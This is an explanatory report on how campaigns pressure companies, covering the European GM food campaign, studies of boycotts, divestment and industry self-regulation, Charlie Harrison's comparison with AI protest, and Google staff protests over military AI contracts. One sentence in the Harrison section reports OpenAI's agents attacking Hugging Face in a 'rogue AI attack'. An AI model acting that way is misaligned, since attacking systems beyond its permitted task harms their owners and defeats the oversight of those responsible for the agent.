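Once supermarkets and food makers refused GM ingredients, processors had to find non-GM beans, and farmers had to consider whether anyone would buy a modified crop. According to a press account reposted by IATP, an American farm policy institute, American maize exports to the European Union (EU) fell by 96 percent in a year, and one large processor offered to pay extra for traditional soybeans.

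In May 1999 a Deutsche Bank analyst advised investors to avoid the GM sector, in reports covered by edie's *European bank warns against investing in GMOs*. One was called "GMOs are dead". He thought the crops were safe and useful, but pointed out that people could say the same of nuclear power. Monsanto's shares fell from $51 that May to just over $38 later in the year. According to another report, reposted by IATP, analysts thought the lower price was about right for the company without its GM business, which means investors were valuing that business at roughly nothing.

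The campaign probably didn't cause the whole fall. Monsanto had borrowed billions of dollars to buy seed companies, and a large bank telling its clients to sell can lower a share price by itself. But the stock market was rising at the time. According to Multinational Monitor's *Biotech Futures* (2000), analysts at a second bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, wrote that if anyone was in control, it appeared to be "environment and consumer groups".

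In October 1999 Monsanto made one direct concession, promising not to commercialise "terminator" technology, which would produce crops whose seeds don't sprout, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. The promise cost Monsanto little, because no such crop was ready for sale and the technology belonged to Delta & Pine Land, a seed company that Monsanto was still trying to buy. Monsanto could also still use contracts and patents to stop farmers from saving its seed. The promise has lasted, and sterile-seed crops have never reached the market.

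Monsanto did not promise to stop developing GM crops, and it went on selling them across the Americas. *Monsanto's genetically modified organisms*, a case study from the Swiss business school IMD, concludes that public pressure obliged the company to give up a promising strategy, which is an overstatement if the strategy means the crops themselves. Pressure may have changed more minds at other companies. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug firms, finds that protests against biotechnology weakened its supporters inside the companies and shifted some investment away from projects in Germany.

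### How approvals stopped

Campaigners were also lobbying governments. Under a 1990 law, every GM crop needed EU approval, whatever its traits, and national governments could object or ask for more data. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were already wary, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied them with studies and scientists. By 1998, requests for more data had brought approvals to a halt. In June 1999, five governments said openly that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules.

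The supermarkets weren't the main cause of this. Some countries had banned particular GM crops in 1997, before the supermarket Iceland made its promise. But when the largest food companies dropped GM ingredients, governments could see that consumers didn't want them, and there was no longer a strong retail lobby in favour of GM food. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributes the outcome to "peculiar circumstances" that let campaigners deflect the European Commission's plans for a time.

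The informal halt ended in 2004, but farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Europe does import large amounts of GM soy for animal feed.

### Were the campaigners right about safety?

Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients because shoppers disliked them, which is not evidence that the ingredients were harmful. In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed two decades of research and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Britain's Royal Society said the same year that there was no evidence a crop is dangerous to eat just because it is GM. In 1999 it had examined the most famous alarm of the period, Arpad Pusztai's claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and judged the study flawed.

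The academies' findings don't address every objection to these crops. The American report called the spread of weeds and insects that resist the crops' defences a major agricultural problem. People can also reasonably want labels, or worry about a few companies owning the seed supply, without believing the food is poisonous. But much of the campaign was about health, and the evidence is against those claims.

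### Growth elsewhere, and the law of 2026

Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996, 39.9 million in 1999 and 185.1 million in 2016, according to figures Mohorčich cites. Most of that land is in the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India. Farmers there saved money or labour, and much of the harvest became animal feed, oil, syrup or cotton, which shoppers rarely think of as GM food. American regulators also judge a crop mainly by its traits, so they didn't single out genetic modification for suspicion.

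American buyers could still stop a GM crop if consumers would eat it directly. Farmers stopped growing a GM potato after restaurant chains worried about campaigns against their French fries. European preferences also affected farmers elsewhere, because exporters feared losing the European market. The campaign kept GM crops off most European fields and narrowed the range of GM crops sold elsewhere, but it didn't stop the technology from spreading.

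The EU is now loosening its rules for newer methods such as gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's existing DNA without adding genes from another species. The European Parliament adopted the new rules on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they entered into force on 16 July and that most will apply from 17 July 2028.

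The law creates two categories of plants. Those with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding will be exempt from most GM rules, though their seed must carry a label. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and countries can ban their cultivation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

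Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't enter the more lightly regulated category, however small the change to their DNA. Those are the two traits that made GM crops successful in the Americas. Almost three decades after the first modified soybeans arrived, the EU is easing its rules for a different technology while keeping them strict for crops like Monsanto's.

### Harrison's comparison with AI

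In 2023 the researcher Charlie Harrison studied this campaign to see whether protests could lead to a pause in American AI development within about five years. GM food seemed a useful comparison because powerful companies were promoting a profitable new technology that had not yet caused a disaster. Harrison surveyed six historians and spent 70 to 80 hours on the history. He spent only about ten hours applying social movement research to AI, and was less confident about that part. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

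He found some reasons for optimism. The GM protests he studied were small (he found none in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people), but they attracted a lot of coverage. So did a small protest in 2023 when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited London. "Trigger events", shocking incidents that make people notice a problem, could also change opinion quickly. BSE and the news in 1997 that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep did this for GM food, although neither involved a GM crop, so opinion on AI might change quickly without an AI disaster.

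Harrison thought the main obstacle to a pause was that no party in power supported one, whereas the GM campaigners had allies in several governments. He also doubted that campaigns aimed at AI companies would stop development, because the companies weren't building models for short-term profit (OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022), people used AI in too many ways to boycott it, and many of the best models were free. But he thought such campaigns might win particular safety policies, and cited Google's decision not to renew a military AI contract.

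Some of this is out of date. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. It now has paying customers to lose, though its investors may still care more about future growth than this year's sales. Harrison also thought AI companies were lobbying less than biotechnology firms had, and warned that this could change. It changed in 2025, when technology investors and executives launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. By his figures, the biotechnology industry spent just over $140 million on lobbying in the United States from 1998 to 2003.

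He also wrote that there had not yet been a clear warning of large-scale harm from AI, and suggested that an AI trying to hack a data centre might be one. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Fortune described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The political obstacle remains, at least in the White House. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

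Schurman and Munro's work also suggests that businesses would find AI harder to give up than supermarkets found modified soy. Supermarkets gained little from modified soy and could buy ordinary soybeans instead. A company that relies on AI to write software gains much more from it, and its best alternative is usually another frontier developer's model. Pressure on such customers could move business from one developer to another, which might be enough to win a safety policy but would be much less likely to stop development.

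## Studies of many firms on boycotts, divestment and self-regulation

People mostly remember the boycotts that worked, so researchers have also collected many cases by a fixed rule and counted the results. These studies cover boycotts, protests, share sales and industries that promised to regulate themselves. Most of the effects they find are smaller than the famous cases suggest.

### How often boycotts win something

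In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), Brayden King writes that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some sort of concession, drawing on his own and earlier research. He used five national newspapers to find boycotts of listed companies in the United States that began between 1990 and 2005. His sample had 133 boycotts and 189 targets. Religious complaints were the most common (23 percent), ahead of racial discrimination (13 percent) and the environment (11 percent).

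The share for all boycotts is probably lower, since this research covers only those that newspapers reported. The concessions can also be small. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with a gold Toyota badge on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would spend 35 percent more with minority businesses. That counts as a win, just as closing its most profitable division would, so the figure of a quarter doesn't measure how often companies give up anything expensive.

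Boycotts seem to work more through publicity than through lost sales. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King said that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, because shoppers tend to stick to their habits and the people calling for the boycott may never have been customers, as with PETA's boycott of KFC. Another reason for doubt, according to the economist Phillip Leslie, is that each shopper would like other people to make the sacrifice and knows that her own purchases make little difference.

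Even when sales fall, it is hard to show that a boycott was the cause. In 2003 some Americans stopped buying French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that sales fell by 26 percent at the worst point and by 13 percent over six months. But Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues argued that sales of French wine had been declining for years, and found no effect from the boycott after accounting for that decline and the holiday season. Smith & Wesson's losses were unusual because the people angry with it were its own customers.

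The link between publicity and concessions has a similar problem. Newspapers give more space to boycotts over issues that readers already care about, and companies might have responded to those issues even without the coverage. So doubling a campaign's coverage may not double its chance of winning concessions.

Companies can also respond to a boycott without conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases about good works, such as charity or disaster relief, from 221 boycott targets. The average company issued 2.4 in the six months before the boycott and 3.4 in the six months after. Heavier coverage of the boycott led to a bigger increase, and none of the releases mentioned the boycott. Publicizing good works costs much less than changing the practice that prompted the boycott.

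The effects may be larger over many years than a count of immediate concessions would suggest. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. They argue that companies under repeated attack set up board committees and publish reports on social issues, mainly to defend themselves, and that doing so makes them more receptive to later demands.

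All these boycotts also date from before social media made it easy to start one. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) notes that the six largest American newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, and suggests that the later surge in boycotts overwhelmed the public. By 2017 King had come to suspect this too, and thought a company might do better to wait for attention to move on.

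### Protests and share prices

King and the sociologist Sarah Soule had earlier studied how protests affect share prices, using 342 protests against American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. For each protest, they estimated how the company's share price would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and subtracted this from its actual movement. If a share that usually tracks the market falls by 1 percent on a day when the market rises by 1 percent, the difference is minus 2 percent.

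On average, shares in the targeted companies did about 1 percent worse than expected over the 26 days around a protest. But some of those companies had also announced earnings, layoffs or other important news at the time. Once King and Soule removed these cases, the average shortfall was only 0.4 percent, which is borderline statistically significant.

Shares fell about 4 percentage points more when the protest concerned workers, and 5 or 6 points more when it concerned consumers. Each additional paragraph of coverage in the *Times* was associated with a further fall of 0.1 percentage points. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a measurable difference.

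King's later research found clearer effects for boycotts. According to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), shares fell by about half a percent when activists announced a boycott, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if it continued. Investors initially shrugged off boycotts of the most admired companies, but these attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies too obscure to be ranked. (Leslie notes that earlier studies typically found small or insignificant effects on share prices.)

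For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of half a percent is $50 million. The company might well drop an advertisement to avoid that loss, but not a product that earns $50 million every year. If investors expect the company to give in, part of the fall may also reflect the cost of the concession rather than the cost of refusing.

### Share sales and bank loans in South Africa

Divestment campaigns pressure a company through its owners. The best-known campaign targeted companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, about 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s.

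Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested whether the South Africa boycott hurt companies that did business there. Part of their study measured how markets reacted to ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986 (TIAS, *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived*, 2008). They found little discernible effect on banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. Most of the companies did too little business there for it to matter much to their value. The shares also seem to have moved from investors who cared about apartheid to investors who cared less.

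Lenders had a much larger effect. At the end of 1984 South Africa owed foreign banks about $19 billion, of which some $12 billion was due within a year, according to *Banks squeeze South Africa*, a newspaper report from August 1985. It could manage this only if the banks kept renewing their loans. In July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency in response to unrest, and Chase Manhattan decided to stop lending. The rand fell 11.5 percent within a few hours of the news, The Press reported in *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985). European banks quickly followed Chase, according to Euromoney's *Backs to the wall in Pretoria*. When a borrower may run out of dollars, each bank has reason to demand repayment before the others do. Within weeks South Africa had suspended repayments.

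Bank refusals to renew loans and investors' sales of shares had such different effects mainly because a refused loan takes money away from the company, while a sold share only passes to another investor and leaves the company's cash unchanged.

The banks' refusal probably wasn't a profit sacrifice, though. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Suspends Debt Repayments* reports that they cited both the unrest and political pressure at home, and the unrest gave them good reason to fear for their money. By April 1986, four American banks, including Wells Fargo, had announced that they would not renew loans or make new ones until apartheid ended. An anti-apartheid campaigner told Multinational Monitor (1986) that Chase, whose decision had set off the crisis, had made no such promise. This suggests Chase was mostly worried about risk.

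The banks also didn't demand full repayment at once. A later agreement in effect renewed the frozen loans for three years and let banks convert them into ten-year loans on terms that suited the South African government, according to Multinational Monitor (1988). The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the country's foreign debt had still fallen by about $4.7 billion by 1990. It fell partly because South Africa repaid some loans and partly because banks were reluctant to lend more. From 1986, American law also banned new loans.

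Divestment may have helped to bring about that law by keeping apartheid in the news, but such an effect would barely show up in a study of share prices. The debt crisis's contribution to the end of apartheid is even harder to judge, because years of resistance inside South Africa, wider sanctions and the end of the Cold War also came before it.

### Why selling shares barely raises a company's costs

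A divestment campaign could still hurt a company that needs new money. If fewer people are willing to own its shares, it may have to offer the remaining investors a higher return, which would make some of its projects no longer worth doing. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the size of this effect.

Suppose a tenth of the stock market consists of companies that some investors object to, and that the objectors control a tenth of all the money invested. When they sell, the other nine tenths have to hold everything, so each of them ends up with about 11 percent more of these shares than before. They want to be paid for the extra risk, but there isn't much of it. The shares are a small part of what they own, and mostly rise and fall with the rest of the market. If the correlation is 0.9, only 19 percent of the variation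 in these shares (1 − 0.9²) is independent of the market. Suppose also that they are about as volatile as the market, and that investors normally earn 6 percentage points a year more from shares than from safe bonds. The extra return they require is then about

6 × 0.10 × 0.19 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 0.013 percentage points.

A company that had to earn $80 million a year to justify a billion-dollar factory would now have to earn about $80.13 million, and would almost certainly still build the factory. If the objectors controlled half of all the money, the required return would rise by 0.11 percentage points. They would have to control about 90 percent to raise it by one percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen, using real market data, also conclude that divestment has too little effect to change companies' investment decisions.

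Their argument assumes that there are plenty of other buyers. South Africa could borrow from only a limited number of banks, and a private company with a few large backers may be in a similar position. There is also some evidence that long-running, widespread disapproval matters. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares returned roughly 3 percent a year more than comparable shares, which would mean that these companies pay more for capital because many institutions avoid them. But David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later found that the difference disappeared once they accounted for how profitable the companies were and how cautiously the companies invested.

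### Voting instead of selling

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that investors who dislike what a company does should usually keep their shares and vote. If a company spent $10 million to prevent $100 million of harm to other people, a shareholder who owned a hundred-thousandth of it would lose $100. If she cared about other people even 1 percent as much as about herself, she would value their net gain of about $90 million at $900,000 and vote for the spending. If most shareholders voted the same way, the company would have to spend the money, and shareholders who care only about money would pay their share too. If she sold her shares instead, one of those shareholders might buy them and get her vote.

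This is one of the few ways a company could really sacrifice profit, because its owners would be choosing to have less money. But founders sometimes hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else, and most shareholder resolutions in the United States are only advisory. Fund managers, who cast most of the votes, are also usually supposed to look after their clients' returns.

Investors who want change therefore tend to argue that it will be profitable. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund that owned about 0.02 percent of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three board seats with the support of much larger investors. But the fund had argued that Exxon's strategy was bad for shareholders, so its victory isn't evidence that shareholders would accept lower returns.

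### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Loans gave banks power over South Africa, and climate campaigners hoped loans would give banks similar power over polluting companies. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the UN-sponsored Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Membership later passed 140.

Banks' climate commitments seem to have changed little. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied bank lending in 19 European countries. Banks that had made commitments lent less to the polluting industries they had targeted, but so did banks that had made none. Companies that borrowed from the committed banks were also no more likely to set their own climate targets.

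Membership, however, became costly. Republican officials in the United States investigated the large banks, and some states refused to do business with those they accused of boycotting oil and gas companies. Officials also argued that the banks might be breaking competition law by acting together. The six largest American banks left the alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The remaining members loosened its rules in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer, and the alliance shut down in October.

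Brazil's soy traders faced similar threats when they abandoned their moratorium three months later. Unlike the banks, which each set their own targets and never had to turn away a particular borrower, the traders had jointly refused to buy from particular farms.

### Self-regulation by chemical makers and nuclear operators

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a code of good practice called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Its members had to promise to reduce pollution, prevent accidents and listen to people living near their plants. But for more than a decade the association didn't require independent checks that members were keeping these promises, and it didn't expel those that weren't.

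Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for.

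This doesn't prove that the programme was useless, because pollution was falling across the industry and the programme may have encouraged non-members to cut theirs too. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by how toxic it was, than comparable plants. In a separate study, however, they found that membership cut accidents by about two thirds. Perhaps members took more care over accidents because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

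The American nuclear industry did better. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by the end of that year the companies that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. All of them joined. The institute sends a team of experts to grade each plant every couple of years. It doesn't publish the grades, but it has shared them at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

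Embarrassment alone probably wouldn't have been enough. The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear companies feared each other's mistakes, because a second serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and regulators against every reactor in the country. They also had little to lose by helping each other. Most were regional monopolies, so they weren't competing for customers, and they could usually pass the cost of safety on to those customers. The industry's own insurer required them to belong to the institute and considered its grades when setting premiums.

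The government could also shut a plant down. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years, but little had changed. While the reactors were idle and the company was losing money, the institute took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

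The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The institute's work can't explain the whole decline, because the regulator had also tightened its rules and operators earn nothing from a reactor while it is off. Every operator belonged to the institute, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, as there were in the chemical industry. The institute and the regulator also both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel.

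### Estimates made with AI in mind

Charlie Harrison, who studied the GM campaign, also made much quicker estimates of how protest had affected six technologies, again with AI in mind. For each decision, such as a ban, he guessed how likely it would have been with and without protests and took the difference. A rise from 20 to 50 percent, for example, would count as an effect of 30 percentage points.

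| Decision | Who made it | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policies, 2019 | Government | 40–70 |
| Cancelling SCoPEx, an experiment in reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | University | 30–60 |
| Halt to approvals of GM crops in Europe, late 1990s | Governments | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards nuclear arms control, 1980s | Government | 20–40 |
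| German phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | Government | 10–30 |
| Cancelling SPICE, a British experiment similar to SCoPEx | Universities | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | Governments | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's move | Governments | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | Government | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | Government | 1–15 |
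| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | Governments | 1–10 |

These are Harrison's rough guesses, based on two to five hours of work on each case, and the ranges reflect his judgement rather than a calculation. He originally treated each outcome as certain once people protested, which exaggerates the effect of protest, but he changed his definition after a reader pointed this out. He also looked for technologies that had faced both protest and restraint, so the table can't show how often protests fail.

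No company made any of these decisions, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to persuade AI companies. Governments made most of them and universities made the rest. In the SCoPEx case, Harvard's advisers did put a test flight on hold within weeks of an open letter from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people, but Harrison himself thinks universities are easier to move than companies that have already invested heavily. The table is slightly better evidence that protests can influence governments.

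The research group AI Impacts has studied a question closer to whether companies ever sacrifice profit. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, draws lessons from three case studies by the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger on nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, which SCoPEx was meant to study) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

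AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost a thousandth of that. Challenge trials might have brought forward COVID vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. AI Impacts thinks people held back mainly because of strong social norms, especially where regulators could enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing with doctors and perhaps its survival. Scientists also had a lot of influence while a field was young. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on studying geoengineering, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

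It is much less clear whether anyone in these cases gave up money. A faster vaccine would have benefited the public, but Pfizer would have sold about as many doses either way. No company could have charged the world for cooling the climate. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that anyone in these cases resisted temptation. It also warns that some of its conclusions are very speculative. The cases help show how norms and regulators can slow a technology down, but they are weak evidence that companies will turn down profits.

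AI Impacts sees further reasons for caution in applying them to AI. Many people have already built careers in the field, so a taboo on the research would be harder to establish. Inspectors can recognise a half-built nuclear plant, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. If a single system could cause a global disaster, rules as effective as those for nuclear power might not be enough.

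The temptation has also grown. AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, using figures from about 2023. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. Unlike the vaccine makers, these companies expect to keep much of the value they create.

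## Google staff and military AI

A company keeps its cash when investors sell its shares, and it can usually replace a few lost customers, but it may struggle to replace the engineers who build its products. In 2018 Google's employees used this leverage to get the company out of Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google to refuse a classified military contract, but Google signed it within hours.

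### Project Maven

The Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 so that software could label vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone video, a job analysts had been doing by eye. Google joined that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, without a public announcement. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist of Google's cloud business, warning colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media".

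Reporters revealed the contract in March 2018. Google said the work wasn't "offensive", but the military could use the same analysis to find people to attack. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology", according to a New York Times report in the Bend Bulletin, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018). At least a dozen people resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

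On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. According to Fox Business' *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash*, she attributed the decision to the employees' backlash. She had a reason to credit the staff she was addressing, but the leaked emails support her account, because they show that Google's sales team had expected the work to grow a few months earlier.

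The protesters didn't get everything they asked for. Google kept working on Maven for nine more months, and the AI Principles that Pichai published a week after Greene's announcement were narrower than the policy in the letter. Google promised not to build weapons, or any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone else to do so. It also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Software that sorts drone footage might not have counted as a weapon under that wording. The principles were a unilateral commitment, like the supermarkets' egg pledges. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to them.

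### What Google gave up

Greene had told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, a member of the defence sales team put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. She also linked it to the Pentagon's planned move to cloud computing, for which the main contract, JEDI, was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Because of Maven, the Pentagon was already speeding up a security certification that Google needed for other government work, which she called "priceless".

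| Work | Value per year | Share of Google's 2017 revenue ($110 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Maven under the first contract | $10 million | 0.01% |
| Maven as the sales team expected it to grow | $250 million | 0.2% |
| JEDI, if Google had won all of it | $1 billion | 0.9% |

In October 2018 Google stopped competing for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications. The certification problem suggests it might have lost anyway. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled it two years later, so no company earned the $10 billion.

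### Why Google listened in 2018

Few people could do advanced AI research at the time, and Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and universities were all trying to hire them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, spent $138 million on about 400 employees in 2016, or $345,000 each. According to the New York Times, many of Google's top AI researchers were worried about Maven, so Google risked losing the people who were hardest to replace.

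Suppose 100 researchers had left over Maven, and that replacing each one cost a year's pay at DeepMind's average. Google would have lost about $35 million. If a fifth of its income from Maven was profit, the existing contract earned it $2 million a year, so dropping the contract was clearly cheaper. A programme worth $250 million a year would have earned $50 million annually, and the same threat might not have been enough. (Losing researchers could also have cost Google far more than their pay, since their work improved its search and advertising.)

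Google was also unusually open with its employees, who could question executives at weekly meetings and argue on internal mailing lists. The protesters had their own group, the Maven Conscientious Objectors, with an online forum that Reuters saw, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. These channels helped thousands of people learn about a contract their employer had kept quiet and find colleagues who objected. The protesters were also lucky that the contract was due to expire, so Google could leave without breaking it.

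### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

Google's next disputed contract, Project Nimbus, was much harder to leave. Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion deal in 2021 to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. It covers the military as well as the civilian public sector, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021). That May, more than 250 Google employees asked the company to end its contracts with the Israeli army and other institutions that they said supported violations of Palestinian rights.

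Israel had prepared for such demands. Data Center Dynamics reported that, according to a lawyer at the country's Finance Ministry, the tender requirements barred the companies from shutting down their services or refusing to serve particular parts of the government. In Bangladesh, a binding agreement had helped unions hold clothing brands to their promises, but this contract protected the customer. Google would have had to break it and risk a lawsuit to satisfy the protesters.

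Google said Nimbus was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", according to KQED. But documents published in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) show that Google's general terms of service don't cover the contract. The Washington Post later reported that Google had given Israel's military greater access to its AI tools after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

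On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day, and organisers put the eventual total at about 50. Google said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity, which some denied. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

Occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a letter, so the dismissals don't show that Google would have fired the 2018 petitioners. But the company had already become less open. In 2019 it replaced weekly staff meetings with monthly ones and discouraged political arguments at work. In January 2023 it announced 12,000 job cuts, which gave employees another reason to worry about their jobs.

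### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications that it had promised not to pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained why in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that countless organisations were using AI as a general-purpose technology, and that countries were competing to lead it. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security. They said Google would now weigh the benefits and risks of each project and stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

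Their point about general-purpose technology is somewhat persuasive. Google had adapted its software to drone footage for Maven, whereas a chatbot can summarise a training manual or help plan an air strike, and neither is its main purpose. This was a good reason to rewrite the pledge, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped the ban on weapons altogether.

Competition with other companies probably mattered as well. According to Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, the pledge had made Google an outlier among leading AI developers. By then OpenAI was working with the military manufacturer Anduril, and Anthropic with the defence contractor Palantir, while Microsoft and Amazon had sold to the Pentagon for years. Google may also have wanted to please the new Trump administration, though Hassabis and Manyika didn't mention this. Trump had returned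 to office two weeks before the change, and Google was among the companies that gave a million dollars to his inauguration committee.

### The classified contract of 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all defence personnel access to Google's Gemini chatbot. Google added Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, in March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Both were for unclassified work. Google and the Pentagon then negotiated over using the company's models on classified networks, where Google's staff would know little about how the military used them.

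More than 600 employees wrote to Pichai on 27 April asking him to reject all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to guarantee that Google did not become associated with harms such as lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). Google signed the deal the same day.

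The deal, worth up to $200 million, lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. The contract rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* (2026).

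The contract was worth only about 0.05 percent of the $400 billion 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google had more to fear from the government's reaction if it refused, since the Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over similar uses. Fewer employees also protested than in 2018. The 600 signatories made up about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's staff, though some who agreed with them may have been afraid to sign. The 2018 protesters had three months to organise between the first news reports and Greene's announcement, whereas this letter arrived on the day of the deal.

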